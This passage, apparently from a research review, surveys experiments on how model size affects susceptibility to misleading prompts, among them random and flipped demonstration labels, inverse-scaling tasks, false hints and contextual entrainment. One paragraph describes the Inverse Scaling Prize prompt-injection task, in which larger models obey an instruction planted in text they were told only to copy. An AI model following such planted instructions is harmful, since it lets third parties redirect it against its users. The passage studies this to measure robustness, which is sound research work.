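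| Pythia-1B | 0.327 | 0.225 | 31% | 78% | 46% | 32 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.563 | 0.461 | 18% | 78% | 73% | 5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.820 | 0.312 | 62% | 92% | 45% | 47 points |

When the models are ordered by their probability with balanced labels, both the share lost and the label drop fall and then rise, so susceptibility is U-shaped. Random labels cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy by half in this test, although Liu's abstract repeats the earlier finding that they "barely hurt".

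The left side of the U depends on how one measures capability. Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B both have about a billion parameters and score 78% with balanced labels. They are equally capable by either measure, but their losses are very different, and a larger model loses more than either. The left side also disappears if one subtracts the probabilities instead of dividing them, which gives losses of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.51.

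The three models come from three families, so size, training data and design all change together. Llama-3.2-1B is the only model in the middle of the curve, so anything peculiar to it could produce the same dip. One possible cause is a strong prior. With no demonstrations, it preferred the correct label 95% of the time, compared with 80% for Pythia-1B. Even correctly labelled demonstrations made it worse at this task, so relying on them little may have been an advantage.

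Ten seeds are also few for prompts this short. In a two-label version of the task, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 51% with balanced labels and had a spread of 39 points. The last demonstration can have a large effect. Liu found that adding one correct demonstration to seven that had the same misleading label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last and had no effect if it came first. With four labels, a random label in the last position is wrong three times out of four.

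Some of the loss may come from missing labels rather than mismatched ones. If each label is drawn independently, a given label will be missing from all eight demonstrations about 10% of the time. When Liu tested dog items with the label "dog" missing from the demonstrations, accuracy fell to 1% for Pythia-1B, 44% for Llama-3.2-1B and 46% for Qwen3-8B. Missing labels could account for roughly 8 of the 32 points Pythia lost, 3 of Llama's 5 and 5 of Qwen's 47. After subtracting these, the relation between capability and loss would still be U-shaped, but Llama's remaining loss would be close to zero.

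Other experiments are also evidence against a general rule that weak models lose more. The smallest models that Pan and colleagues tested had about a third as many parameters as Pythia-1B, and they lost little performance with random labels. Their study is the closest to a sweep across several model families, and they report no reversal among the smallest models. But Llama-3.2-1B, the most robust model in Liu's test, lost 53 points with shuffled labels in the experiments by Davidson and colleagues, where most tasks had open answers. The same model can therefore lose less than other models on one set of tasks and lose most of its accuracy on another.

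## Experiments that flip the labels

A model that loses little accuracy with random labels may not use the input-label pairs in its prompt, or it may be able to learn from such pairs but find no rule in random ones. Flipping every label helps distinguish these cases because it gives the prompt a consistent but opposite rule. Random guessing scores about 50% on a balanced two-label task, but to score much lower, a model has to distinguish the two kinds of input and give the wrong label for each.

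Researchers often flip only some of the labels. If they flip a share f, and the two labels are equally common, each label in the prompt carries

1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

bits of information about the correct one. That is a full bit at 0% and at 100% flipped, 0.19 bits at 25% and at 75%, and nothing at 50%. A prompt with 75% of its labels flipped is therefore exactly as noisy as one with 25% flipped, but most of its labels follow the opposite rule. At 50% the test is almost the same as a random-label test. The difference is that exactly half of the labels are wrong, whereas tossing a coin for each of 32 demonstrations usually gives somewhere between 13 and 19 wrong ones.

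A score below 50% is good evidence that a model learned the flipped rule only if both labels are about equally common in the prompt and the test. Liu gave six models eight demonstrations that all had the same label, then tested them on items that needed the other one. All six scored 12% or less, which a model can do by repeating the only label it has seen. Invalid answers can also lower the score. Jerry Wei and colleagues note in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) that small models sometimes answer with a word that isn't one of the labels. Such an answer counts as a mistake even though the model isn't following the flipped rule.

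### Five families of models

Jerry Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. Each prompt for a two-label task had 32 demonstrations, 16 per label, with a fresh set for every test item. The six tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, detect hate speech, identify duplicate questions, tell subjective sentences from objective ones (SUBJ), and judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). They did not test the PaLM models on RTE because its prompts were too long for those models.

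With correct labels, larger models did better in every family. As the share of flipped labels rose, small models' accuracy barely changed, often staying above 50% even when every label was wrong. Large models' accuracy fell far below 50%. InstructGPT's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped, and PaLM's lowest score was 31%. Reversing every answer would have lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy to 9.7%, so it did not switch completely. If it reversed its answers on some items and kept them on the rest, it reversed them on about 84% of items.

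Jerry Wei and colleagues plot the accuracies at 50% flipped labels but don't give the numbers, so the exact drop from random labels is unknown. The drop must have been modest for the small models, since their accuracy was nearly flat over the whole range of flip percentages.

Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that overriding a prior is an emergent ability, meaning one that appears only in large enough models. Base GPT-3 fits this conclusion poorly. Its largest version, davinci, has about 175 billion parameters, making it one of the largest models of known size in the study, yet its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing when every label was flipped. Wei and colleagues count all GPT-3 models as "small" because these models all behave alike, which makes the link between size and flipping partly true by definition.

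Even with correct labels, davinci performed at about chance on duplicate-question detection and RTE, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80%. A model that can't tell the inputs apart can't reverse its answers, so davinci's failure to flip on those tasks is a floor effect, not evidence of a strong prior. The GPT-3 family showed no clear trend with size on most tasks.

SUBJ is an exception in the other direction, as models of every size, in every family, followed its flipped labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues say that the reason is unclear. The models may have had little prior to override, since people rarely write "subjective" or "objective" after a sentence. Small models can also learn this task from the pairs alone, as they beat guessing on it even with meaningless labels. They can do the same for film reviews but did not follow the flipped labels there, perhaps because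 many film reviews online have been called positive or negative.

### Learning a rule without following it

That comparison replaced the usual label words with "foo" and "bar". Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones and gained more from extra demonstrations. On RTE, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. On both RTE and hate speech, the two smaller Codex models scored around chance, while the largest scored above 80%. Numbers, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as "foo" and "bar" for the largest Codex model. GPT-3's davinci was again an exception, losing more accuracy on many tasks than any smaller model in its family.

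Model size had a less consistent effect when the task was to decide whether a weighted sum of numbers was above or below a hidden threshold, which involves almost no language. All three PaLM models could do this for lists of up to eight numbers, with little difference between them. With sixteen numbers, the largest Codex model scored 19 points above chance, and the smaller ones scored at most 9 points above it.

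Together, the two tests show that a model may learn a rule easily and still not follow it when it conflicts with the prior. With meaningless labels, text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, sorted 94% of film reviews correctly. With flipped labels, its answers fitted the demonstrations for only about 20% of reviews, a drop of 74 points. It could learn from 32 pairs, but not well enough to outweigh its existing associations with "positive" and "negative".

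Jerry Wei and colleagues found that this gap between the two tests was generally widest in mid-sized models, forming an inverted U when plotted against model size. The gap measures how far the prior keeps a model from learning a rule it could otherwise learn, which is almost the opposite of susceptibility. The gap is small in the smallest models partly because of a floor effect, since they often guess even when the labels are meaningless.

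With meaningless labels, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and came close to PaLM-62B. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, as it would have if it had followed the flips. Jerry Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves learning from input-label pairs but strengthens reliance on prior knowledge even more. That can't be true of all instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and largely followed flipped labels.

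### The same pattern in Llama

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, using Meta's Llama models at 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested five two-label tasks, including SUBJ, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt, half as many as before. They used 1,000 test prompts per dataset instead of 100 and ran everything five times, so their results should be much less noisy.

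The larger models again did better with correct labels and lost more as the share of flipped labels rose. The small models' performance barely changed and was seldom worse than guessing. This pattern held for both chat and base models, and was at least as strong in the base models. It is therefore not limited to OpenAI's and Google's models, or to tuned ones. The Llama models came from two releases, so size may not be the only thing that varied.

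Jerry Wei and colleagues treat following flipped labels as an ability that small models lack, while Shi and colleagues treat it as a weakness and say that large models are more easily distracted by noise. "Noise" seems the right word when a quarter or half of the labels in a prompt are flipped, and Shi and colleagues' mathematical explanation is about this kind of noise. But a prompt with every label flipped contains no noise, and a model that reverses its answers is following a consistent pattern in the demonstrations.

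### Small open models follow the flips part of the way

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) argues that small models cannot adopt flipped labels at all. The study tests eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using one to eight demonstrations. Its main evidence is an "override rate" of zero in every condition. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which no answer can do, so it would be zero even for a model that reversed every answer.

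The accuracies are more informative, and they don't support such a strong claim. With eight flipped demonstrations instead of eight correct ones, base Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 37.4% on short film reviews, from 92.2% to 41.1% on longer ones, and from 75.2% to 34.6% on hate speech. The scores with flipped demonstrations are well below 50%, so the model had begun to follow the flipped rule. On the short reviews, it scored 83.4% with two flipped demonstrations, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. Accuracy might well have fallen further with 32, although Kossen and colleagues found that the effect of flipped demonstrations eventually levels off.

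The instruction-tuned version of the same model lost an average of 26 points over the eight tasks, compared with 32 for the base version. This agrees with the comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

Some low scores in the study are not signs of learning. On the paraphrase task MRPC, the tuned Llama-3.2-3B scored 33.5% with one flipped demonstration and 33.6% with one correct demonstration. About two-thirds of MRPC pairs have the same answer, so the model was probably giving the rarer answer nearly every time.

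Three of the eight models are from Google's Gemma 3 family, and all three are instruction-tuned. The table shows their accuracy with eight correct demonstrations and with eight flipped ones, followed by the loss in percentage points in brackets. For tasks with more than two labels, Krishna Kumar replaced each label with the next one in a fixed cycle.

| Task | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
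|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 84.2 → 66.9 (17.3) | 90.7 → 81.6 (9.1) | 93.1 → 63.0 (30.1) |
| Long film reviews | 83.2 → 59.2 (24.0) | 92.2 → 81.1 (11.1) | 95.0 → 57.4 (37.6) |
| Hate speech | 73.0 → 35.9 (37.1) | 69.1 → 57.3 (11.8) | 75.1 → 43.1 (32.0) |
| Duplicate questions | 65.6 → 55.3 (10.3) | 80.0 → 74.7 (5.3) | 81.4 → 62.7 (18.7) |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 65.7 → 49.5 (16.2) | 72.5 → 59.3 (13.2) | 78.0 → 72.2 (5.8) |
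| News topics (four labels) | 77.7 → 68.4 (9.3) | 85.0 → 66.2 (18.8) | 86.7 → 46.9 (39.8) |
| Inference, SNLI (three labels) | 43.3 → 37.1 (6.2) | 75.8 → 57.5 (18.3) | 82.0 → 61.7 (20.3) |
| Inference, MNLI (three labels) | 42.6 → 39.6 (3.0) | 70.6 → 61.6 (9.0) | 83.9 → 69.7 (14.2) |
| Average loss | 15.4 | 12.1 | 24.8 |

The 4B model loses the least performance on average and on four of the five two-label tasks. Those four tasks show the same pattern with four demonstrations. Susceptibility is therefore U-shaped within this model family, with both smaller and larger models losing more than the 4B model. Krishna Kumar doesn't mention this pattern and describes the results as independent of scale.

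The 1B model, the smallest, may have followed the flipped labels because it had only a weak prior in this kind of prompt. With no demonstrations, it scored 48.9% on both kinds of film review, no better than guessing, while the 4B model scored 94.1% and 95.9%. The largest model also had a strong prior, but it may have learned enough from the demonstration pairs to override it.

The U-shaped pattern is far from universal, even in this family. The loss shrinks with size on the paraphrase task and grows with size on the three tasks with more than two labels. The 1B model had little accuracy to lose on the two inference tasks, but that can't explain its smaller loss on news topics, where it scored 77.7% with correct labels and still lost only half as much as the 4B model. The curve is also based on only three model sizes.

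Other work also found small models that respond to flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested several designs, including models of just over a billion parameters that use little or no attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate one word to another. All of them gave the flipped answer more often with more demonstrations. This increase is weaker evidence than a score below 50%, because a model that is good at the ordinary task starts with few flipped answers and has plenty of room to improve. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model also learned flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona.

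### A reasoning model with conflicting labels

DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested it on short film reviews in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, following the design of Jerry Wei and colleagues. They used 32 demonstrations, no instructions and 100 test items. They also measured the length of its reasoning in tokens, or word pieces.

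| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 tokens |
| 25% | 94% | 769 tokens |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 tokens |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 tokens |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 tokens |

When all labels were flipped, DeepSeek-R1 reversed nearly every answer. It has been through several rounds of tuning, so this is another case in which tuning did not stop a model from following flipped labels. But the result comes from one easy task, so the 6% is only loosely comparable to text-davinci-002's 22.5%, which is an average over six tasks.

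The reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels were flipped, not at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Noise alone can't explain this, because the labels at 25% are just as noisy and the reasoning there was only a third as long. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that 75% is difficult because most labels contradict what the model already knows, while the correct minority prevents it from settling on a simple reversal. The model's prior knowledge also affects its answers. When three-quarters of the labels were correct, the model gave the correct answer for 94% of the reviews, but when three-quarters were flipped, it gave the flipped answer for at most 70%.

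Written reasoning may help smaller models follow flipped labels too. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model followed them on closed-domain tasks when it reasoned step by step, contrary to the earlier claim that small models can't.

### A gradual change in Qwen3

Accuracy can make the change from ignoring flips to following them look more sudden than it is. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) instead measured probabilities in four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations of an easy distinction, such as animals versus food or English versus Spanish. They calculated a margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. The margin is in nats (natural-log units), so a margin of 1 means the first label is about 2.7 times as probable as the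 other under the model.

They ran each prompt once with ordinary labels and once with the two label words exchanged. From the two margins they calculated how much of the preference came from the demonstrations, R, and how much from the meaning of the words, P:

R = (ordinary + flipped) / 2

P = (ordinary − flipped) / 2

| Model | Ordinary margin | Flipped margin | From demonstrations (R) | From word meaning (P) |
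|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

With flipped labels, the smallest model had almost no preference, and the largest favoured the flipped answer by nearly three to one. Both P and R grow with model size, but R, the part from the demonstrations, grows faster. Even the smallest model learned something from its demonstrations, and nothing in the table looks like an ability that appears suddenly. The model's answer changes only when R overtakes P, so a steady shift in probabilities can produce a jump in accuracy.

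Susceptibility in these models rises steadily with size and shows no U-shaped pattern. Flipping the labels lowers the margin in favour of the true answer from P + R to P − R. This fall of 2R is 2.1 nats in the smallest model and 7.8 nats in the largest. However, the four tasks are very simple, and even the 8B model is small by the standards of 2026.

Gao and Gao also tested an instruction-tuned version of the 4B model. R and P were both about two and a half times larger than in the base model, at 7.30 and 6.75, so tuning made the model more confident but hardly changed the balance between demonstrations and prior. This result differs from those for Flan-PaLM, which resisted flipped labels, and text-davinci-002, which readily followed them.

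A stronger response to demonstrations is useful when the model's prior is wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3 vision-language models with 2 to 235 billion parameters on tasks in which the image contradicted the answer that training would favour. The models were given correct demonstrations. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32.

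### From flipped labels back to random ones

The loss with flipped labels is a poor guide to the label drop. DeepSeek-R1 lost 92 points when all the labels were wrong, but only 24 when half were. The margins in Qwen3 suggest why accuracy can fall so little when only half the labels are wrong. If random labels cancel the demonstrations' contribution and leave the prior's unchanged, which Gao and Gao did not test, the 8B model's average margin for the true answer would be 6.7 nats with gold labels, 2.9 with random ones and −1.1 with flipped ones. The margin with random labels would be much smaller but still positive, so most answers would stay correct even though the model had been learning from the pairs.

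A model that scores far below chance with flipped labels can learn from input-label pairs and override its prior, but it may still lose little performance when labels are random. Accuracy that stays flat as more labels are flipped is better evidence about that loss. If flipping every label barely lowers a model's accuracy, flipping half of them should barely lower it too, as long as accuracy falls steadily with the share of wrong labels. This doesn't cover random draws that also change the mix of labels in the prompt, or losses of confidence too small to change an answer.

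Random labels can also cause errors by leading a capable model to find a complicated rule when no simple one fits the demonstrations. A model has little need for such a rule when every label is flipped, because a simple reversal fits them all. With 75% of the labels flipped, DeepSeek-R1 considered in one of its chains of reasoning whether the labels were reversed, but rejected the idea because some of them did not fit. It ended up classifying the review by whether it contained an even number of the letter "e".

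## Experiments with other kinds of misleading context

The idea that performance follows a U-shaped curve as models grow comes mostly from tests without wrong labels. Its main source is the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that produced the eleven inverse-scaling tasks. McKenzie and colleagues chose the eleven winners from 99 entries and paid people to check the answer keys, because inverse scaling is easy to fake. For example, swapping "true" and "false" in the answers to a set of simple questions would almost certainly make larger models score worse than smaller ones. The checkers agreed with the keys on at least 98% of sampled items in every winning task.

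### Correct demonstrations that mislead

McKenzie and colleagues sort the eleven tasks by the likely cause of the failure. In four of them, a strong prior competes with the prompt. In one of these, Redefine, the model is told that π equals 462 and must give its first digit, and larger models more often answer 3. Another four contain an easier task that a model can confuse with the real one. One task, on a rule of logic called modus tollens, seems to lead models to repeat reasoning mistakes that people often make in writing. The prompts in the last two tasks include a few examples, which McKenzie and colleagues call "correct but misleading few-shot demonstrations".

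In Hindsight Neglect, one of these two, each prompt has ten demonstrations about bets. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing 900 dollars and a 9% chance of winning 5, and he loses the 900. The question is whether he made the right decision, and the label is "N", for no, which is correct. In all ten demonstrations, people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost, so judging a bet by its odds gives the same labels as judging it by its outcome.

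The two rules give different answers to the last question. David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, and he wins. The bet loses him 46.70 dollars on average, so the right answer is "N", but a model that judges by outcomes will answer "Y". The smallest models scored at about chance. Accuracy fell below chance at around 10²² training operations, which the larger models of 2022 had exceeded.

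The other task, Repetitive Algebra, has nine demonstrations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, and then a question whose answer is 39. A model that can't do the algebra will be right if it copies the most common answer and wrong if it copies the most recent one. Model families differed greatly on this task, and in several families the larger models copied the most recent answer more often.

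These prompts mislead because their labels, though all correct, fit an unintended rule as well as the intended one. Random labels, by contrast, usually fit no simple rule.

The four strong-prior tasks resemble the random-label test even less. In Redefine, the prompt is right and the model's prior is wrong, so a model fails when it relies too little on the prompt. Inverse scaling on such a task means larger models are less influenced by the prompt. This also seems to conflict with the flipped-label experiments, in which larger models overrode their priors more easily. The amount of evidence may explain the difference, since Redefine gives a model one instruction, while the flipped-label prompts had up to 32 demonstrations.

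### Where the curves turn

The largest PaLM model that Jason Wei and colleagues tested on these tasks was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. These are the percentage scores on the six tasks where accuracy fell and then rose, with the distractor task they suggest for each.

| Task | Suggested distractor task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
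| Hindsight Neglect | Judge the bet by its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Significant figures | Round by decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Negated questions (NeQA) | Answer as if "not" were absent | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Memo Trap (change the end of a famous quotation) | Recite the quotation | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Resisting Correction (copy a sentence, mistakes included) | Write the likeliest sentence | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
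| Modus tollens | Repeat a common human error | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |

Performance ends higher than it began on only the first two tasks. McKenzie and colleagues raise this objection about three of the others, where the largest PaLM model still does worse than a small one. The modus tollens curve is also suspect because the correct answer to every question is "Yes". A model that always says "Yes" scores 100% and one that always says "No" scores 0%, regardless of how well either understands logic.

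The smallest PaLM model is also hard to compare with the other three, because it was trained on 40 billion tokens and they were trained on 780 billion. The step from 1B to 8B therefore changes both model size and the amount of training data. The whole fall in performance on Hindsight Neglect, Resisting Correction and modus tollens happens at that step. The fall is probably real, at least for Hindsight Neglect, because other model families show it too. The rise has less support. GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect and modus tollens, but it scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

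Accuracy on Repetitive Algebra, one of the remaining five tasks, rose with model size from 22.0% to 90.6%. The task has two possible answers, so 22% is far below chance, and the 1B model was probably copying the latest answer. On this task, the weakest model was the most misled. Wei and colleagues count the other four tasks as inverse scaling. On Redefine, for example, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 44.1%.

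On Prompt Injection, one of those four, performance instead rose and then fell with model size in many of the contest's model families. The prompt asks the model to copy or capitalize sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them, and the last sentence contains an instruction. Small models couldn't do the task, somewhat larger ones could, and the largest began to follow the planted instruction. Because the small models would presumably have failed without that instruction too, the results don't show that susceptibility to it is U-shaped.

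According to the distractor-task hypothesis, mid-sized models have learned the easy wrong task, and the largest have learned to ignore it. Wei and colleagues call this speculative and did not test it. They considered measuring performance on the distractor task alone, but thought this would be an imperfect test because skill at that task might also help with the real one.

Adding one correct worked example to each prompt made the four inverse curves U-shaped or flat. On Into the Unknown, the 540B model's score rose from 36.7% to 47.9%. One would expect this if the example shows the model which of two tasks to do. But the result depends on the example. On Pattern Matching Suppression, which requires a sequence that breaks its own pattern, the largest model scored 24.4% when the example varied from question to question. When the example was always the same, the model scored 0.2% and the curve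 stayed inverse.

The hypothesis applies to labels only if a model can learn a wrong task from them and do it well. Flipped labels meet this condition because a model can learn the opposite rule. But the largest models in those experiments, including DeepSeek-R1, mostly adopted the opposite rule. There was no sign of the last stage, in which a model recognises the wrong task and ignores it. Random labels don't meet the condition because they contain no competing task.

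### Splitting one task in two

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the hypothesis in *Beyond Positive Scaling*. They expanded NeQA, one of the eleven tasks, to 1,718 questions. A typical question is "Child does not want?", with the choices "love" and "marriage" (the expected answer). They split the task into two skills, answering the ordinary question and understanding negation, and measured each separately in two series of GPT-3 models.

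The researchers measured question answering by removing the negation from the questions. They measured understanding of negation by asking whether pairs such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" are the same or different. Question answering improved roughly in a straight line as models grew. Scores on negation followed an S-shaped curve, staying low up to a certain model size and then rising rapidly.

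A little algebra shows how these two curves can produce a U. Let *a* be the chance that a model answers the ordinary question correctly, and *u* the chance that it takes account of the "not". If the two are independent, its accuracy on the negated question is

accuracy = ua + (1 − u)(1 − a) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(u − ½)

When *u* is below one half, the second bracket is negative, and every improvement in question answering lowers the score. A model with *a* = 0.5 scores 50% however well it handles negation. A model with *a* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.1 scores 26%, and one with *a* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.9 scores 82%. Across these three models, accuracy on ordinary questions rises steadily, but the score falls by 24 points and then rises by 56.

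The shape of the curve then depends on where *u* crosses one half. The curve shows inverse scaling if the crossing is beyond the largest model tested, steady improvement if it is before the smallest, and a U shape if it is in between. Zhang and colleagues found all three shapes on the same questions. GPT-3 showed inverse scaling with a plain prompt, a U-shaped curve when the prompt included a hint about negation, and steady improvement when it included demonstrations with written reasoning. The measured negation curve also began to rise at a smaller model size when the prompt was stronger, as this account predicts.

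This is good evidence that two skills can combine to produce a U-shaped curve, but it covers only one task. The experiments used 100 questions, so the scores are noisy. Zhang and colleagues also drew those questions from a subset on which larger models did better when the negation was absent. That made the pattern easier to study, but it partly guaranteed the first half of the explanation.

### False hints

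A prompt can also mislead a model with a false hint, which doesn't require demonstrations. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" to questions from standard multiple-choice tests when A was wrong. They compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families, mainly by the share of accuracy each lost. On average across the tests, the larger model lost a smaller share in every family.

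Some individual results don't follow the averages. The next table shows the share of accuracy lost on two of the tests, calculated from the published scores. MMLU tests knowledge of many school and university subjects, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

| Family (smaller and larger model) | MMLU, smaller | MMLU, larger | LogiQA, smaller | LogiQA, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 79% | 29% | 47% | 55% |
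| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B) | 95% | 64% | 75% | 92% |
| Phi-3 (mini, medium) | 60% | 46% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral (7B, 8x22B) | 58% | 49% | 62% | 68% |

On MMLU, the larger model resists the false hint better than the smaller one in all four families. On LogiQA, it resists worse in all four, and its score with the hint is about the same as the smaller model's or lower, except in the Llama family, where it is three points higher. The larger Llama and Gemma models also lose a larger share of their accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. One possible reason is that the models had to choose a letter immediately, without writing out any reasoning. A larger model may recall a fact that contradicts the hint, but it can't work through a chain of logic in the same way, so it may have little to counter the hint with.

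Samsami and colleagues gave the models true hints to test whether the larger ones are less influenced by hints in general. Nearly all the models then scored close to 100% on most of the tests. The 70B Llama model went from 82% to 99% on MMLU, so it does use hints when it has no better answer of its own.

In a control experiment, researchers also told the models to choose a wrong answer on purpose. Larger models usually obeyed better, and so scored lower, but Gemma was an exception. On a science test called ARC, the larger Gemma model scored 58% normally and 69% when told to answer wrongly. Gemma was an exception only in this experiment, since its larger model did resist false hints better on average.

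In a third check, Samsami and colleagues tested whether models had memorized the test questions. When they removed the questions from MMLU and left only the answer choices, most models still scored above the 25% expected from guessing. So did a model whose training data contained no MMLU questions, and its accuracy declined similarly to that of a model deliberately trained on them. The researchers conclude that memorization is unlikely to explain the resistance, though they can't rule out that it contributes.

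With two models per family, the experiment can show whether resistance rises or falls with capability, but not whether the trend is curved. It is fair evidence against one part of the U-shaped hypothesis, that strong models are easily misled, when the hints are simple and concern facts the models know.

### Copying from the prompt

Language models tend to give a higher probability to any word already in the prompt, even an irrelevant one, an effect called contextual entrainment. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how this effect changes with size in seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They put a short text before a factual question and recorded how much the text raised the logit of a wrong answer. A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities, and an increase of 1 multiplies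 the word's odds by about 2.7.

They fitted a power law to the results, with E for the increase and N for the number of parameters:

E = a × Nᵇ

A negative exponent *b* means that the pull of the context weakens as models grow.

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Increase at 111M | Increase at 13B | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." (false) | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
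| "The capital of France is Paris." (related) | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 |
| "Dolphins are mammals." (irrelevant) | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
| "Telescope." (an arbitrary word) | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

According to these fits, a false statement influences a model ten times as large about half as much, while an arbitrary word influences it about 1.6 times as much. The exponents had the same signs in a second model family, Pythia.

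Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at continuing patterns from the prompt, which includes repeating words, and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they know. An arbitrary word makes no claim to reject, so only the first ability applies. This explanation fits the data, but they measured only the models' outputs and did not look for the two processes inside the models.

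Larger models are pulled more strongly toward the arbitrary word, but that doesn't mean they give it as their answer more often. Putting "Telescope" or a similar word in the prompt lowered the correct answer's lead over that word from 6.3 to 5.5 logits in the smallest model and from 10.4 to 8.2 in the largest. The lead shrank more in the largest model but was still wider than in the smallest. As in the tests of Codex with buggy code, susceptibility rises with size while performance on the misleading prompt improves.

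The effect of false statements, by contrast, shrank a great deal in larger models but still mattered. On average, every model except the largest still favoured the false answer over the true one. The false statements reduced the correct answer's lead by 6.5 logits at 111 million parameters and by 1.1 at both 1.3 billion and 13 billion, so most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied whole sentences instead of single words. They measured how much a sentence's presence in the prompt raises its probability as the model's reply. They compared 20 models of different sizes from the Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For true but unhelpful sentences, the effect was weaker in larger models, which agrees with the earlier result for related statements. For false statements, the effect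 grew slightly with size, whereas Kukreja and colleagues had found that it fell most steeply for these.

The two measures may not be comparable. A larger model probably gives a false sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France" a lower initial probability, which leaves more room for an increase once the sentence is in the prompt. The models and prompts also differ, and neither study tested the other's measure.

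Liu and Chu found a second effect that grows with model size, in which a sentence in the prompt also raises the probability of sentences on similar topics that are not in the prompt. For opinion statements, this increase in log-probability per token went from 0.06 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.27 in the largest, while the increase for the sentence in the prompt fell from 3.91 to 3.35. They infer that small models mostly copy and that large models respond more to the topic.

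These shifts change the answers models give. When Liu and Chu let the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write freely, its accuracy on factual questions fell from 79.4% to 22.4% after a false statement. The instruction-tuned version started at almost the same accuracy but fell only to 55.3%. They also reduced the copying by switching off 2% to 4% of a model's attention heads, the parallel units that carry information from one part of a text to another. Across six models, this cut entrainment by nearly half and lowered accuracy on questions without added context by 2.3 points.

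### A consistent false theory

The closest of these tests to flipped labels is FakeContext-Bench, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, built from 700 false theories in seven subjects, with five questions for each. The prompts give worked examples of a false theory and then ask a question about the real world. In one, a user claims to have discovered a "motion force" equal to mass times final velocity divided by time:

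F = M × V_final / t

Three demonstrations follow the false formula. The prompt then describes a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds, and asks for its actual average net force. The false formula gives 24 newtons, while the correct one, which uses the change in velocity, gives 8.

Li and colleagues count answers that match reality (R) and answers that match the false rule (C), and define the Reality Rate as R / (R + C). The rate excludes answers that match neither, so it measures how often a model follows reality rather than the false rule when it applies one of them. They also tested the models on ICLEval, a general test of in-context learning. The results for the Qwen3 base models are below, in per cent, with the breakdown of answers where the paper gives it.

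| Model | ICLEval | Real answer | False rule's answer | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 44.85 | – | – | – | 27.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.21 | 20.60 | 53.89 | 25.51 | 27.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.66 | 23.06 | 60.74 | 16.20 | 27.51 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.25 | 19.29 | 60.66 | 20.05 | 24.12 |

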